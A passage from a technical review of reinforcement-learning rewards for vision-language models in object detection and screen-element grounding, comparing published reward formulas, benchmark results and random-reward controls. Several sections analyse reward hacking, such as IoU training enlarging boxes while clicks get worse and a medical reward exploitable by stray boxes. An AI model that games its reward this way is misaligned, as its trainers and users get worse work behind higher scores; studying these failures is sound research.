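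Under odLength, outputs stayed short even though Shen and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero for detection. Removing the incentive to add extra boxes was enough, without a penalty on how far the model moved from its starting point.

The paper gives two precision figures for the odLength model, 67.34 in its tables and 57.57 in its text. The lower figure also appears in Om AI Lab's earlier post, along with 50.93 for the untrained model, so the team probably rescored both models for the tables. The supervised fine-tuning baseline has a precision of 53.15 in both the post and the tables, so it may not be comparable with the tables' figures for the other two models. mAP is the safer comparison, at 18.5 for the baseline and 21.1 for odLength. The repair raises scores in the post too, but by different amounts than in the paper, from 11.4 to 18.8 on COCO and from 12.0 to 30.2 on OVDEval.

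Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some outside confirmation in *Artemis*, where they ran VLM-R1 on COCO's validation images and measured an mAP of 21.6, against 15.4 for the untrained model. The training data mattered as well as the reward. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO instead of D³, the model reached only 12.6 on filtered COCO, below its starting point.

The penalty makes a model more cautious, and Shen and colleagues warn that this can slightly reduce recall. They trained models of three sizes with odLength, and precision improved more than recall at each size.

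| Model size | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 56.06 → 67.34 | 33.79 → 43.84 |
| 7 billion | 54.73 → 74.46 | 33.36 → 41.20 |
| 32 billion | 57.26 → 74.04 | 47.58 → 48.67 |

Recall still rose every time, so if the penalty limited recall, it did so only by making the gain smaller. We don't know how much smaller, because nobody trained the same models with a milder penalty. The Hugging Face post has a more direct comparison for a different penalty, one on repeated boxes. Adding it to another detection reward barely changed precision, from 76.95 to 77.08, and lowered recall from 59.11 to 57.98.

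### The "OD aha moment"

Shen and colleagues also report that odLength led the model to reason in a new way, which they call the "OD (object detection) aha moment". The model first wrote down which of the listed objects were present and only then drew boxes, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. In Om AI Lab's illustration, the model gets a picture of a tennis player and eight descriptions. It writes that the scene is about tennis and that there are no swans, apples, masks, volleyballs or yoga poses. It then boxes the racket once and the player twice, once for each of two descriptions that fit.

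The example shows only that the model sometimes reasons like this. Shen and colleagues don't measure how often it does, or whether the written check improves the boxes. The 2025 review *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* repeats the claim as a finding without new evidence.

Other examples in the same team's Hugging Face post suggest the opposite. In one, a trained model's entire reasoning was "4", followed by boxes around four plastic chairs. In another, the reasoning was "image.", followed by a box around an iron door. In a third, the model wrote only that it had carefully analysed the image, then boxed one of five listed objects without writing any check for the other four. These runs included rewards that favour short answers, so they don't isolate the effect of odLength. The team also notes that separate training runs settled into different reasoning patterns,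 which makes it hard to attribute any one pattern to the reward alone.

The OVDEval scores give the claim limited support. With odLength training, the 3-billion-parameter model improved most at recognising celebrities (from 13.2 to 55.0) and landmarks (from 21.3 to 47.9), but supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains (to 50.4 and 50.7). The score on descriptions of relationships between objects is better evidence, because odLength training raised it from 13.1 to 21.5 while fine-tuning left it at 13.1. Careful checking should also help with descriptions involving position or negation, but the model did slightly worse on these than before training.

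Results from Sun and colleagues' model, Artemis, suggest that detecting familiar categories doesn't require written reasoning. Its format reward for detection is 1 for an answer without a reasoning section and 0.5 for an answer with one, and it reached an mAP of 31.0 on COCO. Artemis had trained on COCO images and VLM-R1 had not, so the 9.4-point gap between them is weak evidence about the value of reasoning. A comparison of two models trained with odLength, one with a reasoning section and one without, is still missing.

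### Matching each box to one object

Other developers dropped mAP and paired the boxes directly. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VisionReasoner*, used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. Each pair can pass three checks: an IoU above 0.5, box coordinates within 10 pixels of the true ones, and a centre point within 30 pixels. Each pass adds 1 divided by the larger of the two box counts, so for any one check the reward is

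$$R = \frac{\text{pairs that pass}}{\max(N, K)}$$

This reward equals odLength when there is one category and one IoU threshold, and the model writes its $k$ correct boxes first. Average precision is then $k/N$, and multiplying it by odLength's factor of $\min(1, N/K)$ gives the same formula, $k/\max(N,K)$. Unlike odLength, matching doesn't depend on the order of the boxes in the list.

The formula also explains the caution. Once the model has drawn $K$ boxes, with $K$ at least $N$, its reward is $k/K$, where $k$ is the number of correct boxes. Adding a box that has probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected reward to $(k+p)/(K+1)$, which is higher only if $p$ is greater than $k/K$. For example, if four of the model's five boxes are correct and a fifth object is still unmatched, another guess raises the expected reward only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. This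 threshold rises with the precision of the boxes already drawn. While there are fewer than $N$ boxes, another guess can't lower the reward, but the model isn't given $N$.

Sun and colleagues charge for missed objects separately. After the same kind of pairing, their reward for Artemis is

$$R = \frac{\text{GIoU} + \text{label} + F_1}{3} \times \frac{\min(N,K)}{\max(N,K)} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{unmatched true boxes}}{N}\right)$$

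GIoU (generalised IoU) extends IoU below zero for boxes that don't touch, so a box that narrowly misses the target scores higher than one far away. The label term checks the category, and $F_1$ is twice the number of correct boxes divided by $N + K$.

For MedMO, a vision-language model for medical images, Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MedMO*, gave each of the $m$ matched pairs a quality score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on GIoU and the distance between coordinates:

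$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum s - \frac{\lambda_{\text{FN}}(N-m) + \lambda_{\text{FP}}(K-m)}{N}$$

The program clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The two weights $\lambda$ set the penalties for missed objects and extra boxes, and both are 0 by default.

The table applies all five rewards to an image with two true boxes. A perfect answer earns 1 under each of them.

| Reward | Each correct box written twice | Both correct, then eight stray boxes | One correct, one missing | One correct, one stray guess |
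|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| odLength | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Artemis | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| MedMO, default weights | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

(The calculation assumes one category and correct boxes with perfect coordinates, and rescales VisionReasoner's three checks to a maximum of 1. For Artemis, it averages GIoU and labels over the matched pairs. The stray guess in the last column has the right label and size but lies 300 pixels to the side of a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high, in an image of 800 by 600.)

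VisionReasoner's rule and odLength score the four cases almost alike. Neither distinguishes a missing box from a stray guess that keeps the total at two, so a little guessing still goes unpenalized. Artemis penalizes missed objects most heavily, which should counteract the caution that a count penalty induces. But it gives a reward of 0.63 for a stray guess and 0.22 for leaving the object out, because the guess restores the count and the algorithm pairs it with the missed object. If the program required a minimum overlap before counting a pair, the guess would receive about 0.3 to 0.4, still more than leaving the object out.

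Only odLength has been tested directly by training with and without the penalty. VisionReasoner raised COCO average precision from 29.2 to 37.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model, but Liu and colleagues report no run with a different divisor. They also used each box's share of the image area as a stand-in for confidence, so these scores aren't comparable with those of VLM-R1. Artemis was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 COCO detection examples before reinforcement learning. A version then trained with only the single-object reward reached 27.5 on COCO, and adding the detection reward raised this to 30.7, so most of the improvement over the starting model's 15.4 probably came from the fine-tuning.

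MedMO's default reward does not penalize extra boxes, and in one respect it is easier to exploit than mAP. If the eight stray boxes come before the two correct ones, mAP drops to 0.2, but MedMO's reward stays at 1 because the algorithm finds the best pairs in any order. The stray guess in the table gets a quality score of 0.61 without touching its object, so a model that has missed something can raise its reward by drawing a box almost anywhere. If an image has no true boxes, the reward is 0.5 whatever the model draws, so the model has no incentive to leave a healthy scan unmarked.

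Even a tiny penalty would change this, for the same reason that a small format weight can act like a large one. With $\lambda_{\text{FP}}$ at 0.01, adding eight stray boxes to two correct ones lowers the reward by only 0.01 × 8/2 = 0.04, but a GRPO group split evenly between rewards of 1 and 0.96 still has advantages of +1 and −1.

Deria and colleagues don't report how many boxes MedMO drew, so it is unknown whether the model learned to draw extra ones. They describe the reward as penalising spurious predictions, but with the default weights it doesn't. Training also included a label check and a penalty for overlong answers, either of which may have kept the lists of boxes short. After reinforcement learning, MedMO's IoU rose from 8.8 to 13.3 on chest X-rays, but by only 0.4 points on each of two other test sets, one of CT lesions and one of bacteria.

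## Screen elements and the size of the predicted box

A program that operates a computer from screenshots has to turn an instruction such as "open the settings menu" into a place to click. Researchers call this task graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. The model returns either a point on the screenshot or a box around the right button, link or icon. If it returns a box, the click goes to the centre. The usual benchmarks are ScreenSpot, which covers phones, desktops and web pages; ScreenSpot-v2, which corrects ScreenSpot's labels; and ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. All three count an answer as correct if the click lands inside the true box.

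For a click, only the centre of the predicted box matters. This gives developers a choice between two rewards. One is IoU, as for photographs. The other is the hit reward:

$$R_{\text{hit}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the centre of } B \text{ lies inside } B^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each reward separately, and the two runs changed the predicted boxes in opposite ways. Training used 900 examples, split equally between mobile, web and desktop screens, with eight responses per example and no KL penalty.

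| Training reward | Size of predicted boxes | Accuracy of clicks | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Shrank | Rose | Fell later in training |
| IoU | Grew | Fell | Rose |

Zhou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) plot these results as curves without giving exact figures, so the direction of each effect is clear but its size is not.

### How overlap can favour a miss

The paper attributes this to GRPO selecting among the boxes the model samples. The update makes large boxes more likely if the larger boxes in a group tend to score higher, and small boxes more likely if the smaller ones do.

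A one-dimensional example shows how the two rewards can disagree. Suppose the target runs from −5 to 5. One response predicts a span of width 10 centred at 4, from −1 to 9. It shares 6 units with the target and the two together cover 14, so the IoU is 6/14 = 0.43. Its centre is inside the target, so the click is a hit. Another response predicts a span of width 22 centred at 6, from −5 to 17. It contains the whole target and has an IoU of 10/22 = 0.45, but a click at 6 misses. In a GRPO group of these two responses, the IoU reward gives the miss an advantage of +1 and the hit −1, which pushes the model towards larger boxes. The hit reward reverses the advantages and pushes the model towards smaller boxes.

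More generally, if a span's centre is off by $c$, widening the span raises its IoU until it reaches the far edge of the target, at a width of $10 + 2c$. The best width is 10 for a centred span and 22 for one that is off by 6. A model that often misjudges positions can therefore raise its IoU by drawing larger boxes. On a small icon, even a slight misjudgement is large relative to the target.

IoU can rank a miss above a hit only when both boxes are poor. A miss has its centre at least 5 units off, so its IoU can't exceed 10/(10 + 2 × 5) = 0.5, and the same ceiling applies to boxes in two dimensions. Any box with an IoU above 0.5 is therefore a hit, so the damage to accuracy should come from screens where the model still draws bad boxes.

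The shrinking is harder to explain, because the hit reward ignores size. A span from −1 to 1 earns the same reward as one that fits the target exactly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that smaller boxes capture the core of the target better and so hit it more often. This is plausible because an oversized box often extends further on one side than the other, which moves its centre. Training would then discourage large boxes, and nothing in the reward would stop the boxes from becoming too small. But the paper supports this explanation only with example images and gives no count of how often small and large boxes hit.

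### The box-size reward

To keep the boxes at the right size, Zhou and colleagues added a third term:

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \frac{1}{s_3} + \frac{1}{s_4}}$$

Each $s$ measures how close one edge of the predicted box is to the matching true edge. It equals 1 minus the distance between them, divided by the width or height of the image. The full reward for their final model was

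$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25 \times \text{IoU} + 0.125 \times R_{\text{box}}$$

With these weights, a hit always scores higher than a miss, because a hit scores at least 1 and a miss at most 0.25. Zhou and colleagues report that when they combined only the hit and IoU terms, one of the two could still dominate training. Adding the box-size term improved accuracy and IoU, and brought the predicted boxes closer to the true size.

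When the box-size reward was used alone, the model did not produce answers in the correct format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the reward scores bad boxes too highly. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a box of the right size that lies 960 pixels to the side of its target still earns 0.67, although its IoU is 0 and the click misses. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a high reward for every readable box does not in itself prevent learning. If an unreadable answer earns 0, as is usual, this reward should strongly favour readable ones, so the cause of the failure remains unclear.

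Despite its name, the box-size term also penalizes size errors only weakly. If the model draws a 100-pixel button twice as wide as it should be, $R_{\text{box}}$ drops by only 0.013, or 0.0016 after weighting. The same mistake halves the IoU, which lowers the reward by 0.125 after weighting. The box-size term has the most influence when every box in the group misses the target completely. The hit and IoU terms are then all 0, and GRPO's normalization turns small differences in $R_{\text{box}}$ into full-sized advantages. The term may therefore have helped mainly by moving distant boxes towards the target.

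The final model, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. These scores don't isolate the effect of the reward, because Zhou and colleagues also gave small targets more weight in training and removed written reasoning, which they had found to lower accuracy.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Zhou and colleagues describe both the shrinking and the growing as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses the term for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Applying this definition requires deciding what the true reward is.

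If the purpose is to click on the right element, the true reward is the hit rate. Training on IoU then fits the definition, because the reward rose while the clicks got worse. Training on hits doesn't, because it rewarded the goal itself, and the IoU that fell as a side effect was not something the reward or the user measured.

The verdicts are reversed when the box has to outline the element, as some systems require. In *GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts a click and a box, and the program zooms in if the box covers less than 3% of the screen. Boxes that shrank during training would trigger needless zooming. *GUI-C²* rewards both outputs, with a weight of 0.6 for the click and 0.3 for the IoU of the box. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) also asks for a separate point and box, and checks whether the point hits the element and how well the box overlaps it. With separate outputs,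 the model can adjust the box without moving the click.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more strictly. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in the starting model's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. By this definition, training on IoU is reward hacking only if the model clicks less accurately after training than before. Zhou and colleagues report a fall in accuracy, but a similar experiment by another group produced a clear rise.

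### Predicting a point instead of a box

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared rewards in *GuirlVG* as one step in a longer search for a good training recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-VL for 500 steps with each of four rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot.

| Output | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 72.6% |
| Box | 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 79.9% |
| Box | IoU | 81.6% |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the target's centre | 82.7% |
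| Point | 1 if inside the true box | 83.4% |

Here the IoU reward raised accuracy by 9 points, possibly because Kang and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, while Zhou and colleagues used none. Laidlaw and colleagues show theoretically that keeping a model close to its starting point can prevent reward hacking, so the penalty may have kept the boxes from growing. This is a guess, because Kang and colleagues don't report box sizes. They also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model changed.

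The threshold reward did worst. No miss can have an IoU above 0.5, so every miss gets zero reward, but so do many hits, including the span with an IoU of 0.43 in the example above.

A point has no size for training to distort, and a reward for landing inside the true box is the same check that the benchmark applies. But the experiment changed the output and the reward together. No run had the model predict a box and rewarded it for the box's centre, so the results don't show which change helped. The scores from the two point rewards differ by 0.7 points, which is too little to interpret. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of several recipes, changing only the random seed, and scores on ScreenSpot-v2 varied by up to 2.6 points within a recipe.

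*GTA1* (2025) reports a larger effect. Its 7-billion-parameter model predicts where to click, and the developers tested adding a reward for written reasoning in the required format, a reward for the IoU of a predicted box, or both. OSWorld-G, the third benchmark in the table, consists of Linux screens.

| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 50.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
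| Hit and format | 46.9 | 93.2 | 67.0 |
| Hit and IoU | 42.2 | 89.2 | 59.2 |
| Hit, format and IoU | 44.5 | 89.3 | 59.9 |

Adding IoU lowered every score, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. This is evidence against rewarding overlap when the user needs only a click, though the size of the drop may depend on the weight given to overlap, which was small in GUI-G1. The plain hit reward is still widely used. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) uses it, and Yuan and colleagues called it the standard recipe in October 2026. The best open models they tested scored 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2. They also found that some clicks outside the true box do what the instruction asks.

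### Partial credit for near misses

A click one pixel outside the box earns the same 0 under the hit reward as a click in the opposite corner of the screen. If every response in a group misses, the model gets no training signal. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced the hit reward with one that falls off smoothly from the target's centre, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

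$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres of the two boxes, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the width and half the height of the true box. The reward is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at the middle of an edge and 0.37 at a corner. A click one full width to the side of the centre is outside the target but still gets a reward of 0.14. The curve widens with the target, so a given error reduces the reward less on a large panel than on a small icon.

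Because their model predicts boxes, Tang and colleagues added a coverage reward with equal weight. It represents each box as a bell-shaped distribution and measures how much the two overlap, so it drops if the predicted box is the wrong size. The table shows the rewards for the target from −5 to 5.

| Reward | Width 10, centred at 4 (hit) | Width 22, centred at 6 (miss) | Width 2, centred at 0 (hit) |
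|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Zhou and colleagues, all three terms | 1.23 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| Tang and colleagues, both terms | 1.65 | 1.30 | 1.62 |

(The calculation uses one-dimensional versions of the formulas. For the box-size term it assumes a screen 100 units wide.)

Both combined rewards score the miss lowest. They also score the tiny span slightly below the full-sized one, even though the tiny span is perfectly centred. This should discourage shrinking.

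Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the Gaussian rewards and reached 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. Their comparison runs reached 87.4% with the hit reward, 85.8% with an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 86.5% with both. They attribute the 5.9-point gain over the hit reward to smoother feedback. However, they list the model at 88.8% before training, so all three comparison runs lowered its accuracy. Training with the hit reward doesn't necessarily do this, since *GTA1* reached 92.4% with it, though from a different starting model. Part of the 5.9-point gain probably reflects weak comparison runs.

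In a more informative test, they applied the Gaussian reward only inside the true box and gave every miss 0, and accuracy was 88.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving credit for near misses, and grading the hits more finely added little.

This helps to explain an apparently contrary result in *GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compared the plain hit reward with a denser one that gave a bonus for clicks close to the centre. The denser reward led to slightly lower accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. It still gave 0 to every click outside the box, so it distinguished only between clicks that were already hits. When all the clicks in a group are hits, GRPO turns differences in their distance from the centre into full-sized advantages, and the model learns to centre its clicks, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The comparison isn't a direct test of the Gaussian reward,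 since the model in *GUI-Spotlight* crops the screenshot over several turns before it clicks.

*WinDOM* (2026) presents the same effect as an advantage and uses a Gaussian reward to keep a training signal when most clicks already hit the target. The results from Lei and colleagues and from the inside-only test suggest that this signal helps little. *POINTS-GUI-G* instead gets its signal by filtering the training examples. Its developers had the starting model try each task eight times and discarded the tasks it solved more than 75% of the time.

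SE-GUI, a model from 2025, gives a different kind of partial credit by adding to the hit reward a term based on the distance $d$ from the target's centre. It scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, three points below the Gaussian model, but the two differ in more than their rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the SE-GUI paper defines the distance term as $(1 - d/d_{\text{max}})^2$, where $d_{\text{max}}$ is the distance from the target to the farthest corner, while the released code computes $1 - (d/d_{\text{max}})^2$. This leaves some doubt about which formula was used to get that score. At a tenth of the maximum distance, the paper's formula gives 0.81 and the code's gives 0.99, so the code penalises small errors far less.

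### Training on random rewards

Tang and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards to check that the content of the reward mattered. Each response got a random number between 0 and 1 in one run, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability in another. Over 3,000 steps, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 90.6% to 87.9% in the first run and from 88.6% to 84.5% in the second. Tang and colleagues conclude that GUI grounding can't benefit from arbitrary rewards.

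The figures are noisy, since the first readings from the two runs are 2 points apart. The run with random numbers finished slightly above the 87.4% that the hit reward had reached, so in this set-up a correct hit reward did no better than random numbers. This is a further reason to doubt the comparison run.

The control was a response to a surprising result from text-only models. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards could improve mathematical reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, but did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on the Qwen model and found that random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or even harmed its performance.

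Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Every response has an advantage of 0 on average, so any lasting gain has to come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what that is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. It adds that the model's starting score was probably too low because the training and testing set-ups didn't match. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the contamination explanation and argues that random rewards combined with GRPO's clipping mainly change how varied the model's responses are.

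*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure dormant abilities. In one experiment, OLMo-2 trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt alone can evidently bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

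On this view, the decline on screenshots is unsurprising. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already clicked correctly 88.8% of the time, so it had little unused ability for training to bring out. Formatting wasn't holding it back either, since accuracy went from 93.3% to 93.2% when a format reward was added to the Gaussian rewards. A weaker starting model could respond differently, as the one in Köksal and Alatan's satellite study did when it got better at placing boxes without any training on boxes. Tang and colleagues tested one strong model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion about GUI grounding in general.

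## Correct clicks that the box check rejects

Interfaces often offer the same action in more than one place. A list of code changes may link each appearance of an author's name to the same profile, and clicking the label of a text field usually puts the cursor in the field. The box check behind the hit reward rejects a click on any of these elements except the annotated one. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens, then trained models with and without credit for the duplicates to see whether the rejections affect learning.

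### Judging a click by its outcome

As an alternative to the box check, they call a click correct if executing it has the same outcome as clicking the annotated target. Let $o(s,p)$ be the outcome of clicking point $p$ on a screen in state $s$, and let $o_b$ be the most common outcome among the points inside the target's box, ignoring points that do nothing. A click is outcome-correct if $o(s,p) = o_b$. The outcome-correct area can extend beyond the box and can exclude parts of the box that don't respond to a click.

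To map that area without labeling the duplicates by hand, Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that opens a page in a browser, clicks a point and records the first effect it detects, which can be a move to another page, a new window, a request that would change data on the server, a dialog, or a visible change. The program blocks page moves and server changes, so every click starts from the same state. It tries nine points inside each interactive element, one just outside each edge, and a coarse grid of points over the whole screen.

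They ran it on two self-hosted applications. On Gitea, a site for storing and sharing code, it made about a thousand clicks per page, and 17.7% of the 4,970 working targets did not match their box. On Django Oscar, an online shop, 31.2% of the 1,224 working targets did not match. Most mismatches came from duplicates, such as a product's picture and title opening the same page. Only 2.6% of the Gitea targets had a box where clicking did nothing in at least a tenth of the area.

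The outcome check can also be wrong. Of 30 disagreements that Yuan and colleagues examined, 28 were real. In one of the other two, the Delete links for three different labels all opened the same confirmation dialog, so the program treated the links as equivalent, although a user would care which label was deleted.

### How many rejected clicks were right

Yuan and colleagues then executed the clicks of three strong models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy under each check and the share of clicks rejected by the box check that had the intended outcome.

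| Model | Gitea, box | Gitea, outcome | Rejected but correct | Oscar, box | Oscar, outcome | Rejected but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5% | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9% | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6% | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7% |

These accuracy gains are probably underestimates. UI-Venus made 130 correct clicks on Gitea that the box check rejected. Accepting them would have added 3.6 points on its own, but the score rose by only 2.0 because some of the model's clicks inside the box didn't reproduce the outcome recorded earlier. Clicks on the exact centre of the box, which should always succeed, failed in the same way 1.9% of the time, so most of the missing 1.6 points is probably measurement error.

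Ambiguous instructions could have inflated the shares of rejected clicks that were correct. When a page has two identical links, an instruction such as *Click the link "1.25.0"* doesn't identify which one has the box. On the 193 Gitea examples with this ambiguity, the models hit the box 28.5 to 35.2% of the time and got the right outcome 90.7 to 100% of the time. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite every instruction as a task, such as "Go to the admin configuration page". With the new wording, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar were still correct, so ambiguous instructions explain only part of the effect.

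ScreenSpot-v2 consists of screenshots, so clicks can't be executed. Yuan and colleagues instead judged a random sample of 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, with the models' names hidden. Two independent reviewers repeated 60 of the judgements and agreed with each other on all but one. Overall, 6.4% of the rejected clicks were correct. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has only one place to click.

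Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a more reassuring conclusion about the box check in *ConClick*. They sampled 500 cases in which a model had clicked an element other than the target, and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, which element fitted the instruction. It chose only the annotated target in 94% of them, so at most 6% were valid alternatives or labelling faults. That 6% is close to the 6.4% from the human audit, though the samples and judges differed. Neither average shows how much of the problem is on web pages.

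Correcting for the wrongly rejected clicks raises scores on ScreenSpot-v2 by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. By comparison, the median gap was 1.15 points across 58 published comparisons between a new model and the best earlier one of its size. More test questions or repeated training runs wouldn't remove the error from these rejections, because it always lowers the score.

Counting these clicks as correct can change a ranking only if some models gain more than others. GTA1-7B gains 1.8 points and UI-Venus 0.6, so UI-Venus's lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. Three pairs of weaker models change places, but none of those reversals is larger than the uncertainty. The corrections for individual models are also rough. GTA1-7B's, for example, comes from 8 correct clicks in a sample of 33. The pattern is clearer in the pooled data, where about 21% of rejected clicks were correct in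 the part of the sample that included the three strong models, against 3% in the part with only 3-billion-parameter models. The share of rejected clicks that are correct may therefore rise as models improve.

### Training with credit for equivalent clicks

The same maps can supply a training reward. Yuan and colleagues split the Gitea examples by page layout, so that the test layouts were new to the model, and removed training examples that the starting model already solved in all eight attempts. This left 1,589, of which 313 had at least one equivalent element. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these with GRPO, using eight responses per example and 396 updates, under three conditions:

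- **Box reward:** the usual hit reward.
- **Outcome reward:** 1 for a click inside the box of the target or of any equivalent element.
- **GUI-Libra:** the box reward, with a KL penalty and smaller negative advantages, a remedy that another group had proposed for multi-step tasks.

They scored the results on Gitea and Oscar by executing the clicks, and used the box check on ScreenSpot-v2 and Mind2Web, a collection of real web pages. The table gives the average over three random seeds per condition.

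| Training | Gitea, new layouts | Oscar | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Box reward | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Outcome reward | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| GUI-Libra | 84.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 86.7 |

Training raised accuracy on three of the test sets and slightly lowered it on the shop. Accuracy with the box and outcome rewards differed by less than a quarter of a point on every test set. ScreenSpot-v2 and Mind2Web couldn't have shown the full benefit of the outcome reward, because the box check also rejects equivalent clicks at test time. But the outcome reward showed no benefit on the two applications scored by execution either.

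A single run could easily have led to a different conclusion. The outcome reward beat the box reward on ScreenSpot-v2 by 1.4 points with the first seed and lost by 1.4 points with the third. Both differences were statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

### Why the missing credit cost so little

The starting model had little left to learn on the affected examples. The held-out Gitea set had 96 examples in which the instruction matched several elements with the same outcome, and the starting model already reached the right outcome on 92% of these examples. After training, every model under every condition reached the right outcome on all 96, but chose the annotated element only 27 to 29% of the time.

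The way GRPO calculates advantages also limits the harm. Suppose the model makes eight clicks, two on the annotated link, five on its duplicate and one on an unrelated button. Under the box reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two clicks on the annotated link get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore discourages a click on the duplicate as much as a click on the wrong button. Under the outcome reward, the seven correct clicks get +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

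But the advantages in a group add up to zero, and a wrong click that earns no reward can never have a positive advantage, so the correct clicks can't have a negative total. In the example, their total is 2 × 1.732 − 5 × 0.577, or about +0.58. The box reward still moves the model away from the wrong button, though less strongly. Its only other effect is to shift the model between two links that do the same thing.

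Even that shift tends to average out in this study. Yuan and colleagues turned each working element with visible text into its own example, up to 40 per page, so two identical links could appear as separate examples with the same instruction and different boxes, leaving the model no consistent preference to learn. If people drew the boxes, they might always mark the most prominent copy, and the model could learn to prefer it, but it would still be clicking a working element.

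Results from text-only training fit this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, and that errors the model can learn to exploit do more damage. In one experiment it covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

False rejections can still harm training if they affect answers that the model has yet to learn. *TinyV* (2025) argues that they slow training in mathematics, and that they often occur because the checker can't match answers that contain ordinary language. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses in mathematics training were correct, and that repairing such errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. On a hard question, a false rejection may remove the only success in the group, which leaves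 the group with no training signal.

In the extreme case, a checker rejects every correct answer of some kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a test whose checker rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, so the error only delayed training. But if the checker rejects everything from one subject, the model can't learn that subject at all. A box drawn around the wrong control would be worse, because in training it would reward the wrong click. The audit of ScreenSpot-v2, which is a test set, found three likely cases, including an instruction to switch a temperature display to Fahrenheit with a box around "Notifications".

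### Longer tasks with several valid actions

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUI-Libra* that failing to credit correct actions does matter when an agent has to complete a task over many screens. Their training data records one person's action at each step, and the reward checks whether the model's action matches it. They call this reward partially verifiable because an action that matches is valid, but one that doesn't match may be valid too.

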